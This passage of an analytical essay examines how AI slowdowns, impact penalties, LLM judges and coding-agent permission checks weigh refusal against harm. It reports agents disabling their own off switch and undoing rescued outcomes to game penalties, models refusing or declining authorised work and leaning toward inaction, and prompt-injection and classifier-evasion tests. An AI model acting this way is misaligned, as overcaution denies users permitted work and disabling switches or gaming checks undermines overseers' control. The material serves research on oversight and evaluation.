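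Bostrom's way of counting can be applied to Amodei's proposal. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths from the day of its launch, which is the assumption most favorable to speed. A two-year delay would then lead to about 124 million deaths, or 1.5% of the world's population, so it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by roughly 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the delay would reduce it by 3.6 points, which is easily enough. If it started at 5%, the reduction would be only 0.9 points, which is too little.

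Amodei does not say how large he thinks the reduction would be. The internet takeover he describes could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage without killing everyone, so his case does not depend on extinction alone. However, two years of slower development would not provide two years' worth of safety research if less careful companies or countries overtook the ones that slowed down.

According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown. The AI researcher David Krueger thought the proposal was too weak and called for an indefinite international moratorium. A moratorium that never ended would be the "never" option in Bostrom's first model. Someone who cared only about the lifespans of people alive today would need to be extremely pessimistic to prefer that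 option.

### Patients and pupils

Others answered that a slowdown would itself harm people. A column on the conservative site Townhall warned of "insights missed, diagnoses delayed, and tools kept from those who want them". It noted that the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026 and had since authorised a program that detects heart attacks the usual criteria miss.

Amodei's proposal concerns the most capable general-purpose models, so all of those devices would stay in use and makers could keep improving most of them. The column itself criticizes people for lumping very different kinds of AI together. Antibiotic research is its better example, because scientists there already use general-purpose models, according to OpenAI. The more medical progress depends on such models, the harder it is for a government to slow the dangerous systems without also slowing the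 useful ones.

An opinion piece in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny argues that much of the harm from a slowdown would fall on the poorest people. It cites a 2024 World Bank trial in which secondary-school pupils in the Nigerian state of Edo used an AI tutor in an afternoon programme. In six weeks they learned as much as other pupils do in a year and a half to two years. Teachers worked with them throughout, so the software may not account for all of the gain. The trial used the AI of 2024, which the article describes as far inferior to what became available later. Pupils elsewhere who still have no tutor therefore need someone to pay for one and set it up, and a slowdown at the frontier need not prevent that. Newer models may teach better, but a slowdown would deprive pupils only of that improvement.

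### Ten years of slower progress

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040* describes an agreement between the United States and China that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan's supporters do not expect people to go without the benefits of AI in the meantime. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan.

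If that is right, counting all deaths before 2040 greatly overstates the harm from delay, because less advanced AI would already be preventing some of them, as propranolol did for patients waiting for newer beta blockers. If medical progress before the launch cut the death rate from 2.5% to 1.25%, the best wait in the main example would rise from about nine years to fifteen.

But economic growth doesn't necessarily reduce deaths. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower mortality quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. He agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait. The forecast of an economy that doubles every year also has no precedent, so it is a weak basis for estimating how many patients would survive the delay.

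If the risk falls by 10% a year, a ten-year wait is best when the starting risk is about 54% and the death rate is Bostrom's 2.5% a year, or when the starting risk is about 19% and the death rate is the present 0.76%. The plan therefore makes sense for people who think the danger is very high, and for people who think it is moderate and use the lower death rate. It makes less sense for anyone who puts the starting risk at a few per cent, unless they also count future generations.

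### Whether development would restart

All these calculations assume that development resumes when the delay ends. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a forum post from 30 November, disputes this. It argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that investors would be slow to return after a pause. A temporary halt could then lead to long stagnation, and superintelligence might never arrive. Bostrom also fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, because each new set of leaders could find its own reasons to wait a little longer.

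Suppose a pause would reduce the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. If development later restarts, the chance of success rises from 80% to 90%. Someone who cares only about reaching a successful launch should therefore support the pause unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above about 11%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. It is presumably lower for Amodei's slowdown, in which companies keep training and selling models, than for Krueger's moratorium, which has no end date.

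## AI methods that score doing nothing as harmless

Bostrom and Amodei disagree about when to slow AI down, but both count the people who would die during a delay. Some methods for making AI agents cautious leave out losses caused by delay. These methods come from research on side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal because its designers forgot to forbid it. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the shortest route. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on changing the world.

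### A reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent this score at each step:

r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s differs from s′, and β sets how much weight that difference gets. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

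There are three main baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at its latest step.

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure of departure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

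d(s, s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) ranges from 0, when the agent cannot get from state s to state x, to 1, when it is already at x. Pushing a box into a corner where it will stay stuck makes many states unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box somewhere the agent can move it from again.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline and a broader measure called attainable utility. Their penalty for an action a is

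sum over other goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect from pursuing goal i after either taking the action or doing nothing. The method divides this sum by a scale factor, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from the reward. The other goals can be random, because breaking things tends to hinder many goals at once. In one simulation, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

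If the penalty's weight, λ, is too large, the agent won't complete its task. In these simulations, reaching the goal ended the run, which cut the agent off from every other goal and made the scaled penalty exactly 1. The reward for reaching the goal was also 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task.

### A vase the agent could catch

Suppose a robot is delivering a parcel when a vase starts to slide off a shelf. The robot can catch the vase without delaying the delivery, and nobody else can catch it. The delivery earns 10 points either way, and β is 1. Here d is the number of objects, apart from the parcel, that differ from the baseline, which is a cruder measure than relative reachability or attainable utility.

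| Baseline | Robot lets the vase fall | Robot catches the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Inaction from the start | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9, or less |
| Inaction at each step | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The vase also breaks in the comparison world under both inaction baselines, so letting it fall counts as no change. If a child were falling instead, the penalty for standing by would still be zero. Turner and colleagues present it as an advantage of the stepwise baseline that it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty".

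The second row includes "or less" because an agent with that baseline is penalized again at every later step while the vase stays whole. Krakovna and colleagues call the resulting incentive offsetting. In their simulation, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. Under most versions of the penalty with this baseline, the agent collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by penalizing each change only once.

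Relative reachability penalizes rescues less because it counts only lost possibilities. A whole vase can still be broken later, so catching it may incur no penalty. The robot would then score 10 whether or not it caught the vase, so it would still have no reason to make the effort.

An agent can receive zero penalty and still score badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) makes this distinction, describing these baselines as reference points for measuring an agent's impact, not for judging how well it performs. If the designers add more than 1 point for catching the vase, the robot will catch it. But the penalty is meant to cover what the designers did not foresee, which may include losses the agent could prevent.

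Turner and colleagues worried about irreversible damage, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment before anyone can correct its instructions. The equipment would be just as broken if it fell while the robot did nothing, but their penalty covers only damage the robot causes.

### The case for the inaction baseline

The starting-state baseline gives the robot a reason to catch the vase, but also a reason to interfere with other changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the dish. It took the dish off the belt when the starting-state baseline was combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility, because eating the sushi is irreversible. It left the dish on the belt with either inaction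 baseline.

An agent rewarded for preventing every loss would also have reason to stop people from cooking, felling trees or demolishing old buildings. A falling vase and a dish on its way to a customer are both about to change permanently. People want the dish to be eaten but don't want the vase to break, and the designers may have left those preferences out of the reward.

There is also a safety reason to penalise improvements as well as losses. In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. Staying on gives it more options than being off, so a penalty on lost options alone would not discourage this. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the versions that penalised any difference. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising any difference can also hinder desirable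 changes.

They also describe a case in which the stepwise baseline penalizes too little. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car adds no damage compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for the spill. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define such a default for every task.

Later work has kept the idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline even for agents meant to be altruistic, partly because not acting then incurs no penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, with deferring or doing nothing as the cautious default, and increase the penalty's weight after bad outcomes. This works if the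 default is safe, but if doing nothing were causing the bad outcomes, each one would push the agent further towards doing nothing.

### The same penalty in an approval decision

The inaction baseline makes sense for a robot working among people who can protect their own belongings. It makes less sense for a reviewer, whose refusal may block the only plan that would have prevented a loss.

The break-even rule also gives refusal a score of zero, but this doesn't bias it towards refusal, because an improvement on the baseline raises the score for approval. An impact penalty of the kind Turner and colleagues use turns improvements into costs. Suppose that a reviewer takes the expected value of a proposal and subtracts β times its total expected change, good or bad:

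pB − (1 − p)H − β[pB + (1 − p)H]

Collecting the terms in B and H gives

approve when p/(1 − p) > [(1 + β)/(1 − β)] × H/B

for any β below 1. With β at 0.5, the fraction in brackets is 3. For a proposal whose benefit is three times its harm, the reviewer would want a 50% chance that it is good, instead of 25%. If β is 1 or more, the reviewer can't approve anything that carries a risk, however many people it would save.

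The fraction in brackets plays the same role as w, the extra weight some people give to harm caused by acting. The parents in Ritov and Baron's second experiment used an average weight of about 1.8, which corresponds to a β of about 0.29. A designer who chose that β as a modest precaution would give the reviewer the same omission bias as the average parent in that experiment. If the penalty counted only losses, the weight would be 1 + β, so a β of 0.5 would raise the threshold from 25% to only 33%.

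### Language models as judges

A reviewer may be a language model that reads a proposal and answers yes or no, with no explicit penalty. Any leaning toward either answer then comes from how its developers trained it.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. In the first of four studies, the models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and their omission bias was stronger than people's. A second study with 474 people found the same bias, and a third with 491 found it in everyday problems adapted from an internet forum.

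Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports a gap between the two wordings of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

The article also describes questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether the question was worded so that this meant acting or carrying on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

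In the fourth study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The version that Meta had tuned to be a chatbot had both biases. The untuned original had neither, and neither did a version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, so tuning in general doesn't seem to be responsible. Maier blames the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, since raters may like a cautious answer without noticing that the model would also give it to the opposite question. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

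### Measurements from 2026

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering. In the first version, a friend is waiting for the driver's permission to kill it, and in the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether the driver should give permission and when asked whether the driver should object leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so it is favoring inaction rather than a particular outcome for the deer.

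The share of such answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, the smaller of two Gemma models. Larger models did better within each family.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

Gemini recommended acting in both versions of 22.7% of the dilemmas, which is just as inconsistent, so its low figure doesn't mean that it was neutral.

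These percentages would probably be lower for ordinary decisions. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, and the eight models in the main comparison averaged about 30% on those but about 17% on a random sample of all available dilemmas. Most of these models were small or old by late 2026, and the study had no human participants for comparison.

"No" also always meant inaction, so a model that answered "no" to every question would score 100% even if it had no preference for inaction. The results may therefore partly reflect the habit of saying "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Another reason for caution is that Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the labels on two options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

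For approval, it may not matter much whether a model prefers inaction or prefers to answer "no". Both preferences lead to refusal if nothing happens until the reviewer says yes, and to approval if a plan goes ahead unless the reviewer stops it. The same model could therefore be too strict in the first kind of system and too lax in the second.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the models. Inaction became less common on average when a model reasoned step by step or stated the relevant moral principle before answering. It became more common when a model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, perhaps because the early answer was often "no" and the model then justified it. This is a reason to ask an automated reviewer for its reasoning before its verdict. But the two helpful prompts also made some models more likely to recommend acting in both versions, so they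 did not simply remove the bias.

### What developers say about refusal

Chat models also make false refusals, which means they decline harmless requests. A model could do this often but rarely recommend inaction in a dilemma, or the reverse. Developers have some control over both behaviours through training.

According to an unofficial online copy of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice". In the same copy, Anthropic describes the risk of too much caution as just as real to it as the risk of harm. According to the official page, the document offers Anthropic's heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values.

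This policy rejects the assumption that refusing is harmless, but it isn't evidence that the models follow it. Claude 3.5 was one of the four models in Cheung and colleagues' study, and later versions may behave differently. The Llama comparison suggests that developers can introduce a bias towards inaction without meaning to, so they need to test for it as well as state a policy against it.

### Two sources of "no"

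An automated reviewer can be biased towards refusal by its metric, its training or both. If both contribute, their effects can multiply. Suppose a penalty with β at 0.5 triples the weight on harm, and the language model supplying the estimates also exaggerates harm by a factor of 1.8. The 1.8 comes from the parents Ritov and Baron studied, and models may differ. For a proposal whose benefit is three times its harm, the reviewer would require a 64% chance that it is good, compared with 25% under the break-even rule.

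Paired questions like the one about the deer can reveal this leaning. A developer can describe the same plan once as waiting for approval and once as due to start unless the reviewer objects. If the reviewer chooses inaction both times, the developer can set β to zero and repeat the test. If the leaning disappears, the penalty caused it; otherwise it comes from the model or the wording of the question, and adjusting the penalty will not remove it.

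## Permission checks on coding agents

Coding agents ask for permission so often that they give researchers an unusually good chance to count false refusals. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer, where a wrong command can delete data or publish a password. Many wait for a person or another AI system to approve each risky command. When an automated check stops a harmless command, it makes a false block, the equivalent of a regulator refusing a good drug.

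Most false blocks delay the user by only seconds and put no one's life at risk. But permission checks make so many decisions that researchers can measure how often they block safe commands and how often they allow harmful ones. Researchers can often check whether a decision was right by running the command in a copy of the user's files.

### Requests that people stop reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure was 97% in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

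Anthropic blames the high approval rate on approval fatigue, meaning that people who see dozens or hundreds of requests a day stop paying attention to them. The rate alone doesn't prove this, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they think it's dangerous.

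Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding experiment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests, a drop consistent with fatigue. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own projects.

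Many users also avoid the permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. It is therefore fair to compare an automated check with what users actually do, which is often to check nothing.

### Auto mode

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether to allow a coding agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. The classifier reviews most other actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving. It treats anything the user hasn't asked for as unauthorised. If a user says "clean up old branches", the agent isn't allowed to delete branches from a shared server,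 because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

The classifier works in two steps. The first is a quick filter that lets most actions through, even though Anthropic designed it to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding whether to block it.

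| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. The second comes from 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both steps could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

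The second step prevents many false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over a million actions the second step prevents about 81,000 false blocks and allows about 104 more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false blocks it prevents. Anthropic says that a false block leads to a single retry, because the agent learns the reason and usually finds another way. If a retry takes 30 seconds, 780 of them take six and a half hours. On these assumptions, the strict filter alone would be better if the average missed action did damage equal to more than six and a half hours of work, as deleting a company's live database easily would. If only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the break-even point rises to about 650 hours.

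A stricter check would also interrupt users more often, and users who are constantly interrupted may turn the checks off. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had caught. The experiment measured only responses to dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-block rate comes from different commands and an earlier version of the classifier.

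Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison is limited because an AI model graded the sessions and users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. Anthropic also estimates that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), but enthusiastic programmers may be both more productive and quicker to try a new feature.

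Outside firms ran some of the tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions planted in what they read, and no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with the checks off, so the models themselves account for most of that result.

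Anthropic sells the product and chose which results to publish, but it concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Dangerous commands and their harmless twins

A reviewer who reads only a command may not be able to tell whether it is safe. The command "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's files define for it, so it might delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another.

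In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks around this problem. In each, the user makes an ordinary request, such as deploying a project, and the tool that does the job also secretly deletes or overwrites another file. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request and command but a tool that does only its job, so any block of the twin's command is a false block. Wu and colleagues then varied what an AI reviewer could see.

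| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the reviewer the whole conversation prevented more than half of the harm but also made it block more harmless commands. Predictions of what the command would do reduced harm further but did not reduce the blocking of harmless twins. The model that made the predictions could not read compiled programs, and the reviewer then blocked every twin that used one. The students in Ritov and Baron's vaccine experiment reacted similarly to a risk group that no test could identify.

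Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, first runs a coding agent's command in a sealed environment with no network access. It records which files change and what the command tries to read or send, then gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why the command was blocked. This process adds about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one. The delay from getting better evidence is almost negligible here, whereas a drug company may need years to find out what its product does.

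The reviewer still has to understand the report. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the reviewer, showing it the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%. Harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, though this could be due to chance. The twin tasks are also fairly easy once the reviewer knows the effects, because the damage always falls on a file the user never mentioned. A reviewer that saw the command and its observed effects, but not the user's request, allowed harm in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and blocked no twins. In ordinary work, whether deleting a file is harmful often depends on the request.

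The results were less favorable on a broader set of 682 tasks. Harm fell from 19.7% of tasks with no approval to 6.7% with Caper, but the share that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. Wu and colleagues report that the rate of "safe outcomes" held steady at about 67%, but this measure counts tasks the agent declined or paused the same as tasks it finished. The agent should refuse some tasks, but combining refusals with successes hides the unfinished work, just as an inaction baseline doesn't penalize an agent for letting a vase fall.

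Under auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and false blocks in 3.9% of their harmless twins. Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's software with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so these figures don't describe the product Anthropic sells. But they support the point that a reviewer can have few false blocks simply because it blocks very little.

Caper's method works only for actions that a computer can try in a sealed environment and undo. It cannot recall an email or reverse a payment, and a malicious program might detect the sealed environment and act harmlessly until it is outside.

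### Showing people the consequences

Human reviewers also do better with more evidence, though reading it takes them longer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send report.csv, which sounds harmless, but the agent has filled that file with raw invoice data.

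One group saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. Another saw the user's original instructions, the history of the file and a sentence stating the combined effect of the agent's steps. The fuller prompt reduced approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 24.2%, but it also reduced approvals of harmless requests from 91.7% to 85.8% and raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

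Whether the fuller version is an improvement depends on how common unsafe requests are. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the fuller version would stop about three more unsafe actions. People would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours reading. The increase in false refusals could be due to chance, since it comes from only seven requests out of 120.

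A third group saw a plain chronological log with the same facts as the fuller version and approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the facts. The layout may also have helped, but Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that it made no difference.

Even with the ordinary prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Both the commands and the situation were different. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and half the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and met one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to what happens in an office.

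### Waiting for an answer

A careful reviewer may also be asleep or in a meeting when an agent needs her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that send their questions to one person. These agents ask for missing information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase, rather than for permission, but an agent that needs permission has to wait for the person in the same way.

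In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. The person is available with probability a and answers at most one question per period. Each task has a delay weight, w, the loss from each period of delay.

A search may save the person an interruption, but each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there at all. Let p be the probability that the records contain it, and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

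q = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance then falls to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%. Suppose the agent has finished its other work and asked its question, but the person is busy. Another search is worthwhile if

q × (η + w/a) > c

where c is the cost of a search and η is the cost of the person's time to answer. The average wait for the person is 1/a periods, so w/a is the expected cost of that wait. If w and η are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a search is worthwhile as long as q is above about 3.3%. The agent should therefore give up after five failures and simply wait. If the person were available only a tenth of the time, it should try seven times.

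When several agents have questions, the person also has to choose which to answer first. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three tasks have no other work left and the person is always available. Task A has a delay weight of 4 and a 75% chance of being resolved by a search. Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance, and task C has a weight of 0.5 and no chance. The example assigns a cost of 0.01 to a search and 0.10 to a question and its answer together.

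| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, answering A first costs 5 for the first period's delay and 0.11 for the question, the answer and B's search. There is then a 90% chance that B still needs the person, which would cost another 1.1, so the expected total is 6.10. This is slightly lower than the total for answering B first, because A is so urgent.

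Adding C reverses the order of A and B, although neither has changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer. If the person helps B in the meantime, she will usually be free for C in the next period, whereas answering A first will usually leave both B and C waiting. A score based on each question separately can't always produce the right order, so a system that lets every agent label its own request as urgent will sometimes put requests in the wrong order.

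The cost of always asking depends heavily on how often the person is available to answer. In 864 simulated cases, a policy of never searching and always asking cost 31% more on average than the best possible policy. The excess was 6% when the person was always available and 60% when she was available a quarter of the time.

The model assumes that whatever an agent finds in the records is correct, which is risky when the agent is looking for permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. An agent that searches old messages for approval could easily make the same mistake.

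### Visible friction and hidden harm

Drug regulators have often faced more blame for harmful approvals than for delays. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that software companies face the opposite pressure. For them, "the cost of friction is immediate and visible", while the harm from an unauthorised action may appear much later, and people tend to attribute it to a freak error.

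The usual tests of AI agents may make them more likely to guess instead of checking. An agent that guesses a missing record number and happens to be right can score as well as one that checked. One that spends extra turns checking may run out of turns and score nothing.

The formula for officials who care only about losses that people trace back to them can also describe reviewers of a coding agent's actions. If an action's possible harm is ten times its possible benefit, a reviewer should require a 91% chance that it is good. But if people trace nine-tenths of the losses from refusals and only a tenth of the harm from approvals, a reviewer who cares only about traced losses would approve at 53%.

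Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's own experiment shows that individual models can still be too cautious. They gave seven models 120 simulated tasks in which the agent should stop and 24 in which the user had clearly authorised the action. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 authorised actions when its instructions told it to work efficiently, but only one after the researchers added mild advice to avoid guessing and make sure the user wanted to proceed. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out only seven even when its instructions said "Do not delay."

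A separate check on each action just before it ran worked better than advice. With this check, the models stopped in 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous tasks and completed 75% to 92% of the authorised ones. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one shifts the result by about four percentage points, but failing to do up to a quarter of what users have approved is still a nuisance.

Whether reviewers lean towards approval or refusal probably depends on who notices the delay and who gets blamed for the harm. A programmer notices every interruption and can turn the checks off, while a password that her agent leaks may cause no trouble for months. This fits Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's argument. But if an agent deletes a company's live database, everyone will know within minutes and may blame the administrator who allowed agents to run unsupervised. The administrator gains little when programmers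 work faster, so her position is more like an FDA official's. Drug regulators can also face visible delay, as with AIDS drugs, and hidden harm, as with Vioxx.

Automating the check may make wrongly blocked commands harder to notice. A programmer sees the permission requests that interrupt her, but when auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent tries something else, and she may notice only that the work is slower or worse. The company can still detect these errors by recording every block, running a sample of the blocked commands in a sealed environment, and counting how many were harmless. A drug regulator can't do this with the medicines it has refused.

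## How approval of an AI's plan can count refusal and delay

When a plan has effects outside a computer, the reviewer has to rely on forecasts. A company can rerun a blocked command to see what it would have done, but nobody can repeat a storm to find out whether opening a dam's gates would have prevented a flood.

### Separating planners from reviewers

Eric Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argues against giving a large task to a single AI agent that plans in private and then acts. In his open agency model, several AI systems propose plans, and different ones criticise and compare them. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate monitors check the results and guide revisions. Each task has a budget and a schedule. The model is meant for long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler thinks a single agent may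 be fine for fast, narrow tasks such as driving.

The model separates roles, and the same highly capable AI could fill several of them. Because one system has to pass the plan to another, the plan must be in a form that others can read. A reviewer can then change it or approve only its first step.

Drexler expects people to discard most proposals, and he calls poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection. Rejecting them is reasonable when there are other plans. If three plans would each prevent a flood, a reviewer can reject two and still prevent it, but the town will flood if she rejects all three.

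More proposals protect against false refusals only if the reviewer's mistakes about them are independent. Suppose she has a 30% chance of wrongly refusing each of the three good plans. She will refuse all three about 3% of the time if her mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if she makes the same mistake about every plan, as a language model that leans towards inaction might.

Drexler describes a design but does not report testing it. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher who writes as davidad outlined his own design, but he later added a note that his research programme, Safeguarded AI, had made the draft largely outdated.

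### A procedure with four possible answers

Drexler's model leaves open how a reviewer should weigh a refusal. The cases in medicine, transport and software suggest a procedure that treats "refuse" and "decide later" as plans with consequences of their own:

1. The planner submits the exact actions, their budget and the latest time at which each would still work.
2. A forecaster who did not write the plan predicts what will happen if the reviewer approves it, refuses it, waits, or approves only part of it.
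3. The forecaster estimates the loss from each hour of delay.
4. The reviewer chooses the answer with the lowest expected cost. If she gives extra weight to harm caused by acting, she states the weight.
5. She records her reasons, the forecasts and what will happen if a deadline passes without an answer.
6. Someone later compares the forecasts with events, for refused plans as well as approved ones.

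A reviewer who forecasts the outcome of waiting has to state what evidence she is waiting for, when it will arrive and what she would do with each possible result. If she would give the same answer whatever the evidence showed, she should give it now. Waiting when no evidence is coming amounts to a slow refusal.

### The reservoir

Suppose an AI system manages a reservoir above a town. There is a 20% chance of a storm, which would cause a flood and 40 million in damage unless the system releases water first. The system proposes to release water now, which would make room for the rain but waste water worth 2 million. Even then, one storm in five would cause a flood. In 12 hours the forecast will be certain, but a release that starts that late would fail to prevent a flood in half of storms.

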